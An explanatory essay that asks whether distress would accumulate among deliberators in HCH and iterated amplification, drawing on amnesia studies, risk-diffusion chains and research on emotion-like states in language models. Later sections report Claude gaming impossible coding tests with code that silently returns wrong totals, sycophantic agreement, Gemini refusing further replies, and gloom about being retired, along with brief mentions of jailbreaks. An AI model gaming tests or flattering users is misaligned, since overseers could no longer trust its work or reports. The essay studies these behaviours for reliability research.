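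Splitting a worry into abstract "why" questions can be useful. Asking why no pandemic has killed everyone may lead to the answer that some people lived too far away to catch it. The next copy can ask whether distance would still protect people from an engineered virus. Watkins's experiments are weak evidence against questions like this, because they concern people thinking about their own lives, not scientists looking for an explanation. "Why do people ignore warnings?" is riskier, since a gloomy copy can answer "because people are hopeless" and feel that it has explained something.

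Splitting a worry into questions about checkable events fits the research best. The copy can see when it has finished, so it has less reason to use its mood to decide when to stop. Another copy can also catch a wrong figure. For example, if an asteroid large enough to threaten everyone hits once every 100 million years, the chance in any one century is about one in a million.

But this method favors dangers that have left records. There are no past cases from which to estimate how likely a powerful AI is to wipe out the species that built it. A copy that trusts only records might add up the risks from asteroids and volcanoes, get a tiny number, and report that extinction is unlikely. The copy should also ask which dangers the records leave out, even though that answer will be less certain than the others. Concrete questions aren't always calming either, and one like "How many days would the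 hospitals hold out?" could feed the worry.

Many of the existential questions in Hugh's tree can't be split this way. He can replace "Is extinction likely?" with questions about events, but no figure will settle whether extinction would be bad.

### One frightened person or many copies

In the catastrophizing interview, one person answers every question. By her seventh answer, the student has imagined being lonely and dropping out, and she carries that mood into the next step. In HCH, each copy gets one question and hasn't lived through the answers that led to it. So the rise in discomfort over the interview doesn't show that copies further down the tree would be more distressed than copies near the top. The findings about stop rules apply better to HCH, because a single copy's mood can sink over a whole day of work.

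Some of the dread could still come from the wording of the questions. "What would be the worst thing about being the last person alive?" may upset someone who hasn't seen the question before it. Researchers could test this with a relay version of the interview, in which a different person takes each step and sees only the previous answer. If discomfort still rose from one person to the next, the wording would be enough to cause the rise. If discomfort stayed flat, the usual rise would probably depend on one person's mood carrying over between questions.

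The interview also doesn't show that worriers' answers are wrong. Worriers gave higher probabilities than other people did, but nobody followed them to see how often the events happened.

Finally, a psychologist in the interview follows a script, whereas Hugh writes his own questions. A frightened copy may divide a question according to what it dreads, because that is what it notices, and the ten copies below it would then answer the wrong questions even if they were calm. A designer could reduce this risk by requiring every sub-question about a forecast to name an event and a date.

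## Would starting each deliberator afresh prevent distress from building up?

HCH can reset every copy of Hugh so that he starts each question in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. It seems distress could then never build up as it does over a catastrophizing interview.

That conclusion needs three premises. The first is that distress mostly harms judgment by accumulating over many questions, as it might in a nurse who doesn't fully recover from one bad case before the next. The second is that distress can accumulate only if something carries over between questions, either a memory or a lasting bodily state such as exhaustion. The third is that a reset removes both. If all three are true, the ten-thousandth copy of Hugh is in no more danger than the first.

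Distress can build up only if something carries over. Whether a reset removes it depends on what the engineers reset. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that buildup is the main danger, because a copy can also become distressed in other ways.

### Feelings that outlast memories

The simplest reset would erase Hugh's memory of the last question and change nothing else about him. Some people with brain damage are in roughly this position. *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (Feinstein, Duff and Tranel, 2010) studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form lasting memories. The patients' sadness and happiness outlasted their memory of the films that had caused these feelings.

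National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* describes the experiment in more detail. Five patients and five healthy people watched funny clips and clips of loss and death. They rated their feelings before and just after the clips, after a memory test, and about half an hour later. The healthy people remembered six to eight times as many details as the patients. One patient cried for several minutes at the sad clips and afterwards couldn't recall any details of them, but she stayed sad for well over half an hour. According to Medical Xpress' *Study* (2010), the sadness of two patients didn't fade over time the way it does in healthy people.

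All five patients showed the effect, but five is a tiny sample. Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014), in *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease*, found the same effect in a larger study of 17 patients and 17 healthy people. The patients' sadness lasted more than 30 minutes, even in those with no conscious memory of the films. Neuroskeptic, in *The Memory Fades, The Emotion Remains*, reports that four patients couldn't recall any facts about the sad films, and that three of them still felt sad half an hour later.

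Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues also reported that people who remembered less stayed sad for longer (a correlation of −.37). They suggest that a person who feels sad for no apparent reason searches for the cause, can't find it, and so pays more attention to the feeling. One of the amnesic patients told the researchers something similar: "when I'm feeling really sad, then I have to find out why." But the correlation includes both Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, so it could reflect some other effect of the disease.

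A later experiment by an overlapping team gives less support to the idea that forgetting prolongs sadness. In *Hooked on a Feeling*, Reschke-Hernández, Belfi and colleagues (2020) had 20 people with Alzheimer's disease and 19 healthy people listen to four and a half minutes of sad songs they had chosen themselves. Some 20 minutes later, sadness was still about 13 points above its starting level on a scale from 0 to 100, and the patients were about as sad as the healthy people. So a feeling can outlast the memory of its cause, but forgetting the cause doesn't necessarily make the feeling last longer.

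People with amnesia can also develop aversions they can't explain. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* describes an old experiment in which Claparède shook an amnesic patient's hand with a pin hidden between his fingers. She was later reluctant to shake his hand, although she had no specific memory of the pinprick. According to *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy for people with profound amnesia, such patients can learn the emotional value of experiences and base decisions on it. If engineers erased only Hugh's memories, he might avoid the subject of death after a hundred questions about it, without knowing why.

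This is a good argument against wiping memory, but it doesn't apply to restoring a complete earlier state. The patients forgot the films, but the rest of their brains and bodies carried on from the state the films had left them in. If engineers could save Hugh's entire state at nine in the morning and load it again for each question, his mood, hormones and aversions would be reset along with his memories, so no sadness would carry over. The flesh-and-blood Hugh can't be reset this way and can only go home and sleep.

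### A bad afternoon

Even a complete reset wouldn't stop distress from starting and growing while a copy works on one question. Hugh has a whole day to work, while minutes of sad music are enough to lower people's mood for 20 minutes. Those listeners sat quietly or took a memory test after the music, but a copy asked about extinction has to go back to thinking about it. Hugh also has to read ten answers from other copies, any of which might upset him again.

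Engineers could shorten each session so that the deliberator has less time to get upset. But eight hours of work in ten-minute sessions would take 48 copies working in sequence, with 47 handovers of notes. None of them could brood for long, but each one after the first would depend on the previous copy's notes. If those notes are alarming, distress can still build up from one copy to the next.

### When the alarm is in the message

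Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, ran an experiment that closely resembles this arrangement. They set up 14 chains of people, seven on nuclear power and seven on food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles that together gave a balanced account, then wrote a message for the next person. That person read only the message and wrote a new one, and so on through eight positions. Each of the 154 participants was new to the chain, so earlier rounds could not have worn anyone down.

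The messages became more negative anyway. The share of negative statements rose significantly along the chains on nuclear power, which participants dreaded more, but not along those on food additives. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two topics in how the messages changed, so the experiment is weak evidence that dread makes the drift worse.

At the sixth position in each chain, one person got only the previous message and another got the message with the original articles. Those given the articles distorted far fewer statements (20% against 61%), but the two groups' messages about nuclear power didn't differ significantly in negativity. With seven people in each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that attaching the original sources to an alarming answer will make the next copy's answer balanced again.

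*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) found that messages lost content as they passed from person to person, while people's sense of the risk grew. If the same happened in HCH, the copy at the top might receive plenty of alarm but few of the facts that could justify it.

Participants in these chains wrote whatever they liked to the next person, while a copy of Hugh in the tree answers a specific question and can compare ten answers. Negative statements can also be true. On the other hand, different people have different biases, which may partly cancel out, while every copy of Hugh adds the same bias. Prior knowledge of the topic was the most useful protection in the experiment. People who had more of it wrote less negative messages, though this was clearer for food additives than for nuclear power.

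Copies can also pass alarm down the tree through the wording of their questions. A copy who starts afresh might be given the question "How would the last survivors die?" by a copy who was already distressed.

### A saved state from a bad morning

A reset returns Hugh to his starting state, so it helps only if that state is a good one. Suppose engineers save his state on a morning when he has slept badly and argued with his wife. All 11,111 copies will start tired and irritable, and resetting them won't change that. He might also be nervous because he knows the engineers are about to copy him.

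To choose a good starting state, the engineers could save his state on twenty different mornings and ask a copy from each the same questions with known answers. They could then use the state whose copy gave the most accurate and best calibrated answers, even if he felt happier on another morning.

This problem is harder to solve in iterated amplification because there is no saved state to choose. The model learns from answers that the real Hugh writes over weeks or months. Suppose he writes 1,000 answers and is so worn down by the last 300 that he gives up early. The model could then imitate a worn-down man some of the time, since 30% of its examples came from one. Starting each question with no memory of the last wouldn't prevent this, because the distress built up while Hugh was writing the examples. Engineers could check for it by slipping the same test questions into the first and last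 weeks of recording, and drop the later answers if those had become worse.

### Eleven failures or 11,111

Rare failures matter in a large tree, whatever causes them. Suppose each of the 11,111 copies independently has a 0.1% chance that distress derails its work. We should then expect about 11 derailed copies, and the chance of having none is roughly 1 in 67,000.

One possible remedy is to ask three copies each question and take the majority answer. If the copies failed independently, at least two would fail on about three questions in a million, so the chance of even one bad majority across 11,111 questions would be only about 3%.

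But three copies with the same starting state, question and surroundings have no reason to respond differently, so a question that derails one may well derail all three. The 0.1% might mean that one question in a thousand always derails Hugh and the rest never do. In that case we should still expect about 11 failures, each with a unanimous vote that would make the bad answer look especially trustworthy.

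The failures could be even more lopsided if everything depends on the saved state. There might be a 99.9% chance that it is fine and no copy fails, and a 0.1% chance that it is flawed and every copy fails. The expected number of failures is again about 11, but the actual number would be either 0 or 11,111. Engineers should therefore check whether copies fail on the same questions before trusting a vote. Small random differences between copies, such as the order in which they read their ten answers, would make a vote somewhat more useful, but they wouldn't remove a weakness in Hugh himself.

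### When a fresh start makes things worse

A reset also prevents Hugh from getting used to what upsets him, the way patients in exposure therapy often do. This is a drawback only if he would habituate rather than become sensitized, with each exposure upsetting him more than the last.

The table shows how his reactions would change if he answered ten disturbing questions in a row with no resets. His first reaction has a strength of 1, assuming that each later one is either 0.8 or 1.2 times as strong as the one before. These numbers are invented.

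| Question | Habituation (0.8 times) | Sensitization (1.2 times) | Reset before every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 2.07 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 5.16 | 1 |
| Average of all ten | 0.45 | 2.6 | 1 |

Resets raise Hugh's average reaction from 0.45 to 1 if he habituates, and lower it from 2.6 to 1 if he becomes sensitized. The possible gain is larger than the possible loss, so someone who knows nothing about Hugh should probably use resets. With these numbers, resets lower the expected reaction as long as the chance of sensitization is above about 26%. However, real sensitization is unlikely to keep growing at the same rate, so the benefit may be smaller than the table suggests.

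The average could also be the wrong measure. Perhaps Hugh thinks clearly until his reaction passes some threshold. If the threshold is 1.5, copies who start afresh always think clearly, while a sensitized Hugh without resets stops thinking clearly from the fourth question on. If it is 0.5, every fresh copy is too upset to think clearly, while a Hugh who habituates would think clearly from the fifth question on.

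Existing research doesn't show whether a deliberator would habituate to distress or become sensitized to it. Trials of therapy for death anxiety suggest habituation, but only with a therapist's help. The crescendo effect in nurses would be an example of sensitization, but it hasn't been properly tested yet. People probably also differ, so the best evidence would come from watching Hugh answer ten existential or philosophical questions over a few weeks.

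If he does habituate, designers could keep the benefit and still use resets by having him work through ten practice questions with a good supervisor and saving his state afterwards. If each question multiplies his reaction by 0.8, every copy would then start with a reaction of about 0.11. In iterated amplification, they would begin recording only after the practice. If the practice also made him overlook moral problems, like a clinical ethicist who has gone numb, they should use an earlier state.

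### Which answers get through?

Designers could add other safeguards to a reset. Each might reduce distress but might also change which answers reach the top of the tree, and an observer who measured only distress would miss the change in answers.

The most obvious option is screening. Engineers could ask candidates about extinction and choose those who stay calm. But some people stay calm because they can think about terrible things without panicking, and others because they don't much care. Screening only for composure wouldn't distinguish between them, so the people selected may take extinction less seriously than those rejected. It would be better to select people who do well on questions with known answers, and to prefer those who know a lot about the subject, given what Jagiello and Hills found about prior knowledge.

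Longer sessions with breaks would give distress time to fade. After a walk, a meal and a night's sleep, a copy may see that his despair was mostly tiredness. Breaks also favor conclusions that still seem right after a rest. These will often be the better ones, but a copy may hold on to a comfortable conclusion more easily than a disturbing one, so he should write down his reasons before a break and review them afterwards. Longer sessions also leave more time to brood, so the schedule has to include activities other than thinking.

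Letting a copy decline protects him from questions he can't handle, and an honest refusal is better than a bad answer. Commenting on paulfchristiano's definition of HCH, Vaniver suggested that a copy could report that he didn't know how to make progress on a problem. A copy could also report, "I can't think about this clearly." But refusals can bias the overall result if people who hold one view decline more often than others. Suppose a hundred different people consider whether human extinction would be a disaster, and 60 of them think it would. If half of those 60 find the subject too upsetting and decline, and nobody else does, only 30 of the remaining 70 answers, or 43%, say it would be a disaster.

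The copy who asked should therefore see how many people declined, and shouldn't treat those who answered as a fair sample. Copies of a single person are less likely to mislead in this way because they will tend to all decline or all answer. If they all decline, the missing answer is at least easy to notice, but somebody else has to provide it.

A gentler option is flagging, in which a copy answers the question and adds a note such as "I was frightened when I wrote this", so that the reader can look more closely. This works only if the copy notices his state and understands it. *Hooked on a Feeling* shows how the understanding can fail. Patients who had forgotten the sad music could report that they felt sad, but when the researchers asked why, one said, "I think my dog died," and another was worried about the future. Healthy people have better memories, but they too can mistake the source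 of a mood. A reader should therefore probably trust a copy's report that he is frightened more than his explanation that the strength of the argument frightened him.

Feinstein thinks the amnesic patients' sadness lasted because they didn't know where it came from. The psychologist Merel Kindt told National Geographic that the researchers could easily have tested this by giving the patients a reason for their sadness, and she was disappointed that they hadn't. If Feinstein is right, an easy improvement would be to give each copy a log of everything he has read that day, so that he can trace a bad mood to a particular message. The copy above him could also use the log to check whether an alarming estimate came from new evidence or from an alarming message.

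Readers can easily misuse a flag by giving less weight to any answer that has one. Suppose five frightened people put the chance of a catastrophe at 30% and five calm people put it at 10%. The average is 20%, but it falls to about 17% if the frightened people's answers count half. The lower figure is better if fear raised their estimates, but worse if they are frightened because they found a good argument that the others missed. A flag should lead someone to check the reasoning, and the answer's weight should depend on what they find. If frightened people learn that readers discount flagged answers, they will also have a reason to stop flagging theirs.

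Of these safeguards, only review by different people directly addresses a weakness shared by every copy of Hugh. A reviewer with another temperament might immediately notice that he changes the subject whenever he gets close to discussing his own death. But reviewers from the same community may share his fears, and reviewers from elsewhere may reject a correct answer because it sounds strange. A panel that has to agree unanimously would tend to approve conventional answers and block unusual ones, which may include some that the tree was built to find.

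It would be better for reviewers to answer the question themselves before reading what Hugh wrote. Nobody in Jagiello and Hills's experiment got the balanced articles and wrote down a view before seeing the alarming message, so we don't know whether that would have helped, but it would be easy to try. Where a reviewer and Hugh disagree, both answers should go up the tree with their reasons, so that the copy above doesn't receive a compromise neither believes.

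## Do language models used as deliberators show anything similar?

In iterated amplification, the copies of Hugh are language models trained to imitate him. A language model has no hormones and doesn't need sleep, but it may still write what a frightened person would write.

Removing Hugh's worn-down answers from the records might not prevent this. Before a model sees any of his answers, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) points out that predicting what people write often requires keeping track of how they feel, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Developers then train the model to play one character, usually a helpful assistant, but they can't specify how it should behave in every situation, so the model may fill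 the gaps with what it knows about people in general. If Hugh's records don't show him reading ten bleak answers in a row, the model may react to those answers the way other people would.

A model's reliability depends only on its outputs, and researchers can measure whether those change after it reads something disturbing. Finding out whether the model feels anything is much harder. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains that finding a representation of fear inside a model wouldn't settle the question, because it could be a representation of the user's fear or of a story character's.

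### Which conversations change a model's character?

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a prophet and a ghost, and recorded its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it writes. They compared these recordings with the model's activity as an ordinary assistant to build the Assistant Axis, a scale that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character.

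They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI system playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about what AI can do and whether it is self-aware. All three models showed this pattern, no matter which of three AI systems played the user.

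In the "philosophical" conversations, simulated users pressed the model about its own nature, and one demanded to know what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out". The conversations weren't about whether death is bad or how to compare infinite values, so they don't show that existential questions in general cause drift. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the models in character. "How often do huge asteroids hit the Earth?" looks more like these requests, which gives designers another reason to prefer questions about checkable events.

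The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If so, the wording of a question may matter more than how many disturbing questions came before it. But the simulated users wrote each message in response to the conversation so far, so the data don't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of earlier ones.

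To test whether drift leads to harmful replies, the researchers had models play a role in one reply, then asked them for something harmful, such as tips for a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the model's usual character, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of .39 to .52. But playing an angel moved a model about as far as playing a demon, and led to fewer harmful replies. Designers should therefore look more closely when a model drifts, but not assume that the drift itself is an error.

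Lu and colleagues also limited the drift in Qwen and Llama by pushing a model's internal activity back up whenever it fell below a typical level on the scale. This cut harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules) by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. But the researchers didn't run these tests in the middle of a long conversation about the model's own consciousness, so the scores don't show whether drift makes answers less accurate.

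The limit pulls a model toward a generic assistant, but in iterated amplification the model has to stay close to Hugh, so engineers would have to change the limit for HCH. They would have to measure how Hugh normally answers and keep the model close to that baseline. Hugh would sometimes have good reason to be shocked by what he read, and a strict limit could remove that justified reaction too.

### GPT-4 takes an anxiety test

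*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 with a standard anxiety questionnaire of 20 statements, such as "I am tense". Scores run from 20 to 80, and 45 or more counts as high anxiety in people. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 when given no text before the questionnaire, and 67.8 after a 300-word account of a trauma, such as a car accident or an ambush. It averaged 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the account.

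Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor. They sent GPT-4 each statement in a separate request, with the story included again each time, so no mood could carry over from one statement to the next. They cite earlier research by Coda-Forno and colleagues in which anxiety-inducing prompts made models more biased, but they didn't test whether GPT-4 made more mistakes after reading about an ambush. The University of Zurich's announcement of the study lists the effect on performance as an open question.

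A skeptic would say that GPT-4 was only continuing a text, since the likely answer to "I am tense" is obvious after a first-person story about an ambush. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, tested how obvious it is by asking three models from other developers what a person who had read the texts would score. The models correctly predicted the direction and rough size of both the rise and the fall in GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 could therefore have produced its scores without any state resembling anxiety. The match doesn't rule out such a state, because a model that had one would give the same answers.

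Schulz and Scheuber also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. In all four models, scores rose after the traumatic stories and fell after the relaxation exercises. In the original study, a passage from a vacuum-cleaner manual had also lowered GPT-4's scores, but this didn't happen again. Claude's scores fell by more than any of the forecasts after the relaxation exercises. This is worth investigating, but it isn't evidence that Claude had been anxious.

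*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with what models report about themselves. Researchers added a pattern associated with pain to the internal activity of small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) and asked them to report their state. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, the models never named it as pain. Adding the pattern changed the kind of state they reported in less than 2% of trials, so their reports mostly followed the text they were given. Larger models may report their states more accurately. But if a model in the tree adds the note "I was frightened when I wrote this", it may only be describing what it has been reading.

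A changed output matters whatever its source. An inflated estimate of a catastrophe misleads the copy above whether the model was afraid or just continued a frightening text plausibly. But this answers the skeptic only where outputs do change. A story about an ambush should most affect answers to a questionnaire about feelings, and it might not affect an estimate about asteroids at all. Researchers could test this by putting these stories before forecasting questions with known answers and philosophical arguments with planted mistakes.

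Small changes in tone can also mislead a reader. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, GPT-5.4 advised patients with an aneurysm, a weak spot in a blood vessel. It used 1.35 hedging words per 100 words when the patient feared the treatment and 1.03 when the patient feared a rupture. A copy of the model that reads hedging as doubt would think the second answer more confident, even if the advice was the same.

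### Wrong, try again

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models various tasks, including impossible number puzzles, and kept rejecting their answers. Another model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. When Gemma 27B's answers to impossible puzzles were rejected over eight turns, more than 70% of the conversations reached a score of at least 5, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

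The growing transcript could also explain what looks like increasing distress. By the eighth turn, Gemma was continuing a long record of failures and apologies, and an even more desperate apology is a plausible continuation.

Distressed answers weren't always wrong. One response with a score of 9 or 10 said that it was breaking down and that the problem was not solvable. If this was one of the impossible puzzles, as seems likely, the response was right about the problem. Soligo and colleagues tested Gemma on mathematics, science and reasoning, but only to check whether a fix for the frustration had damaged its abilities. They didn't compare its accuracy when calm and when frustrated. They also saw some refusals, which a copy in HCH would at least notice. Gemini Flash, for example, declared that it would no longer respond to messages saying "wrong".

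Whether a model shows frustration seems to depend heavily on the training that turns it into an assistant. Soligo and colleagues compared Gemma, Qwen and OLMo with earlier versions that had not yet had this training. The earlier versions were about equally likely to show frustration, but the training made Gemma more likely to show it and the other two less likely. When the models continued a response from a neutral starting point, the assistant version of Gemma showed high frustration 6% of the time, compared with 2% for its earlier version and 0% for the assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo.

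Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 650 of its own calm responses, mixed with ordinary training data, but its responses were as frustrated as before. They then trained it on 280 pairs of responses to the same puzzles, teaching it to favor the calm response in each pair over the frustrated one. This reduced the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3% without lowering Gemma's test scores.

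Iterated amplification is closer to the method that failed, because the model learns by imitating Hugh's answers. Recording him only on good days may not be enough, and engineers may also have to show the model which answers to avoid. This lesson is tentative because it comes from one model and Hugh's records would be much larger than 650 responses.

### Cheating without visible desperation

The best evidence that something like an emotion can make a model's work worse comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and found a pattern of internal activity for each one. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked, a technique called steering.

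Researchers gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude cheated about 5% of the time when they weakened the "desperate" pattern and about 70% when they strengthened it. The "calm" pattern had the opposite effect. Claude cheated about 65% of the time when they weakened it and 10% when they strengthened it.

One task was to add up lists of numbers impossibly fast. In one attempt, Claude wrote code that checked whether the first ten numbers in a list were evenly spaced and, if so, assumed the rest were too and used a shortcut formula. The code could pass the tests, but it would silently give a wrong total for a list whose later numbers were spaced differently. With steering that strengthened the "desperate" pattern, Claude cheated on this task every time, compared with 30% of the time without steering.

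This is a failure of reliability, because Claude pursued a passing grade at the expense of the task. It would also be hard for another copy to catch by looking for frightened language, since the steered model's reasoning in this example was calm and technical, with no clear sign of desperation.

The researchers imposed these patterns artificially by steering, which may push a model further than any real situation would. But in an example without steering, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger as Claude's attempts failed and weakened once a cheat had worked. *Functional Emotion Without Character* objects that such patterns may influence what a model writes only because the model uses them to predict text. Perhaps Claude cuts corners because desperate characters in stories do. That may well be the explanation, but it doesn't make the code any better.

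Strengthening the "calm" pattern also made Claude more likely to agree with users who were wrong, so designers couldn't solve the problem by making every model as calm as possible. A very calm model might cheat less but more readily accept a mistaken assumption in a question. Fear may also change judgments. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that steering a model's emotions shifts its criterion for judging hazards, which is roughly how much evidence it needs before it calls something dangerous.

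Some of Claude's behavior resembled compulsive checking. Patterns associated with feeling unsettled and paranoid were active while it repeatedly rechecked its answers. In one case it counted 22 words, called this its final answer, then its absolutely final answer, and then checked again. The extra checking took time and didn't change the answer.

Sofroniew and colleagues also asked Claude how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would retire it. Its reply was gloomier than the one given by the same model before it was trained as an assistant. The difference was in tone, and the question was about Claude's future rather than humanity's, so the result is weak evidence about how well a model would reason about human extinction.

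### What a fresh context clears

A language model's reply depends on its weights (the numbers set by training) and its context window (the text it is working with). Schulz and Scheuber explain that starting a new conversation with nothing carried over clears the context but leaves the weights unchanged.

| Where the problem is | Example | In a new conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | A story about an ambush | Gone |
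| Weights | Gemma's tendency to despair when rejected | Still there |
| Stored notes | A file in which the model called a problem hopeless | Back once the model reads the file |
| Message from another copy | An alarming answer to a sub-question | Back once the message arrives |

Clearing a model's context probably removes more of an emotion than amnesia did in the patients who stayed sad after forgetting a film. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that Claude has an emotional state that persists in its internal activity. Its emotion-related patterns follow the passage it is processing, though it can pick up an earlier emotion by looking back at the text. Once that text is cleared, the model may have no way to recover the emotion.

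But a copy in HCH has to read answers from other copies, so its context doesn't stay empty for long. In another test, Soligo and colleagues gave models most of a severely distressed response and let them finish it. No model recovered consistently, and even the Gemma model trained to prefer calm responses remained highly frustrated 38% of the time.

The models were continuing those responses as if they had written them, so a message from another copy might affect them less. Researchers could test this by repeating Jagiello and Hills's experiment with language models in place of people, checking how many of the original facts the messages kept and how alarming they became.
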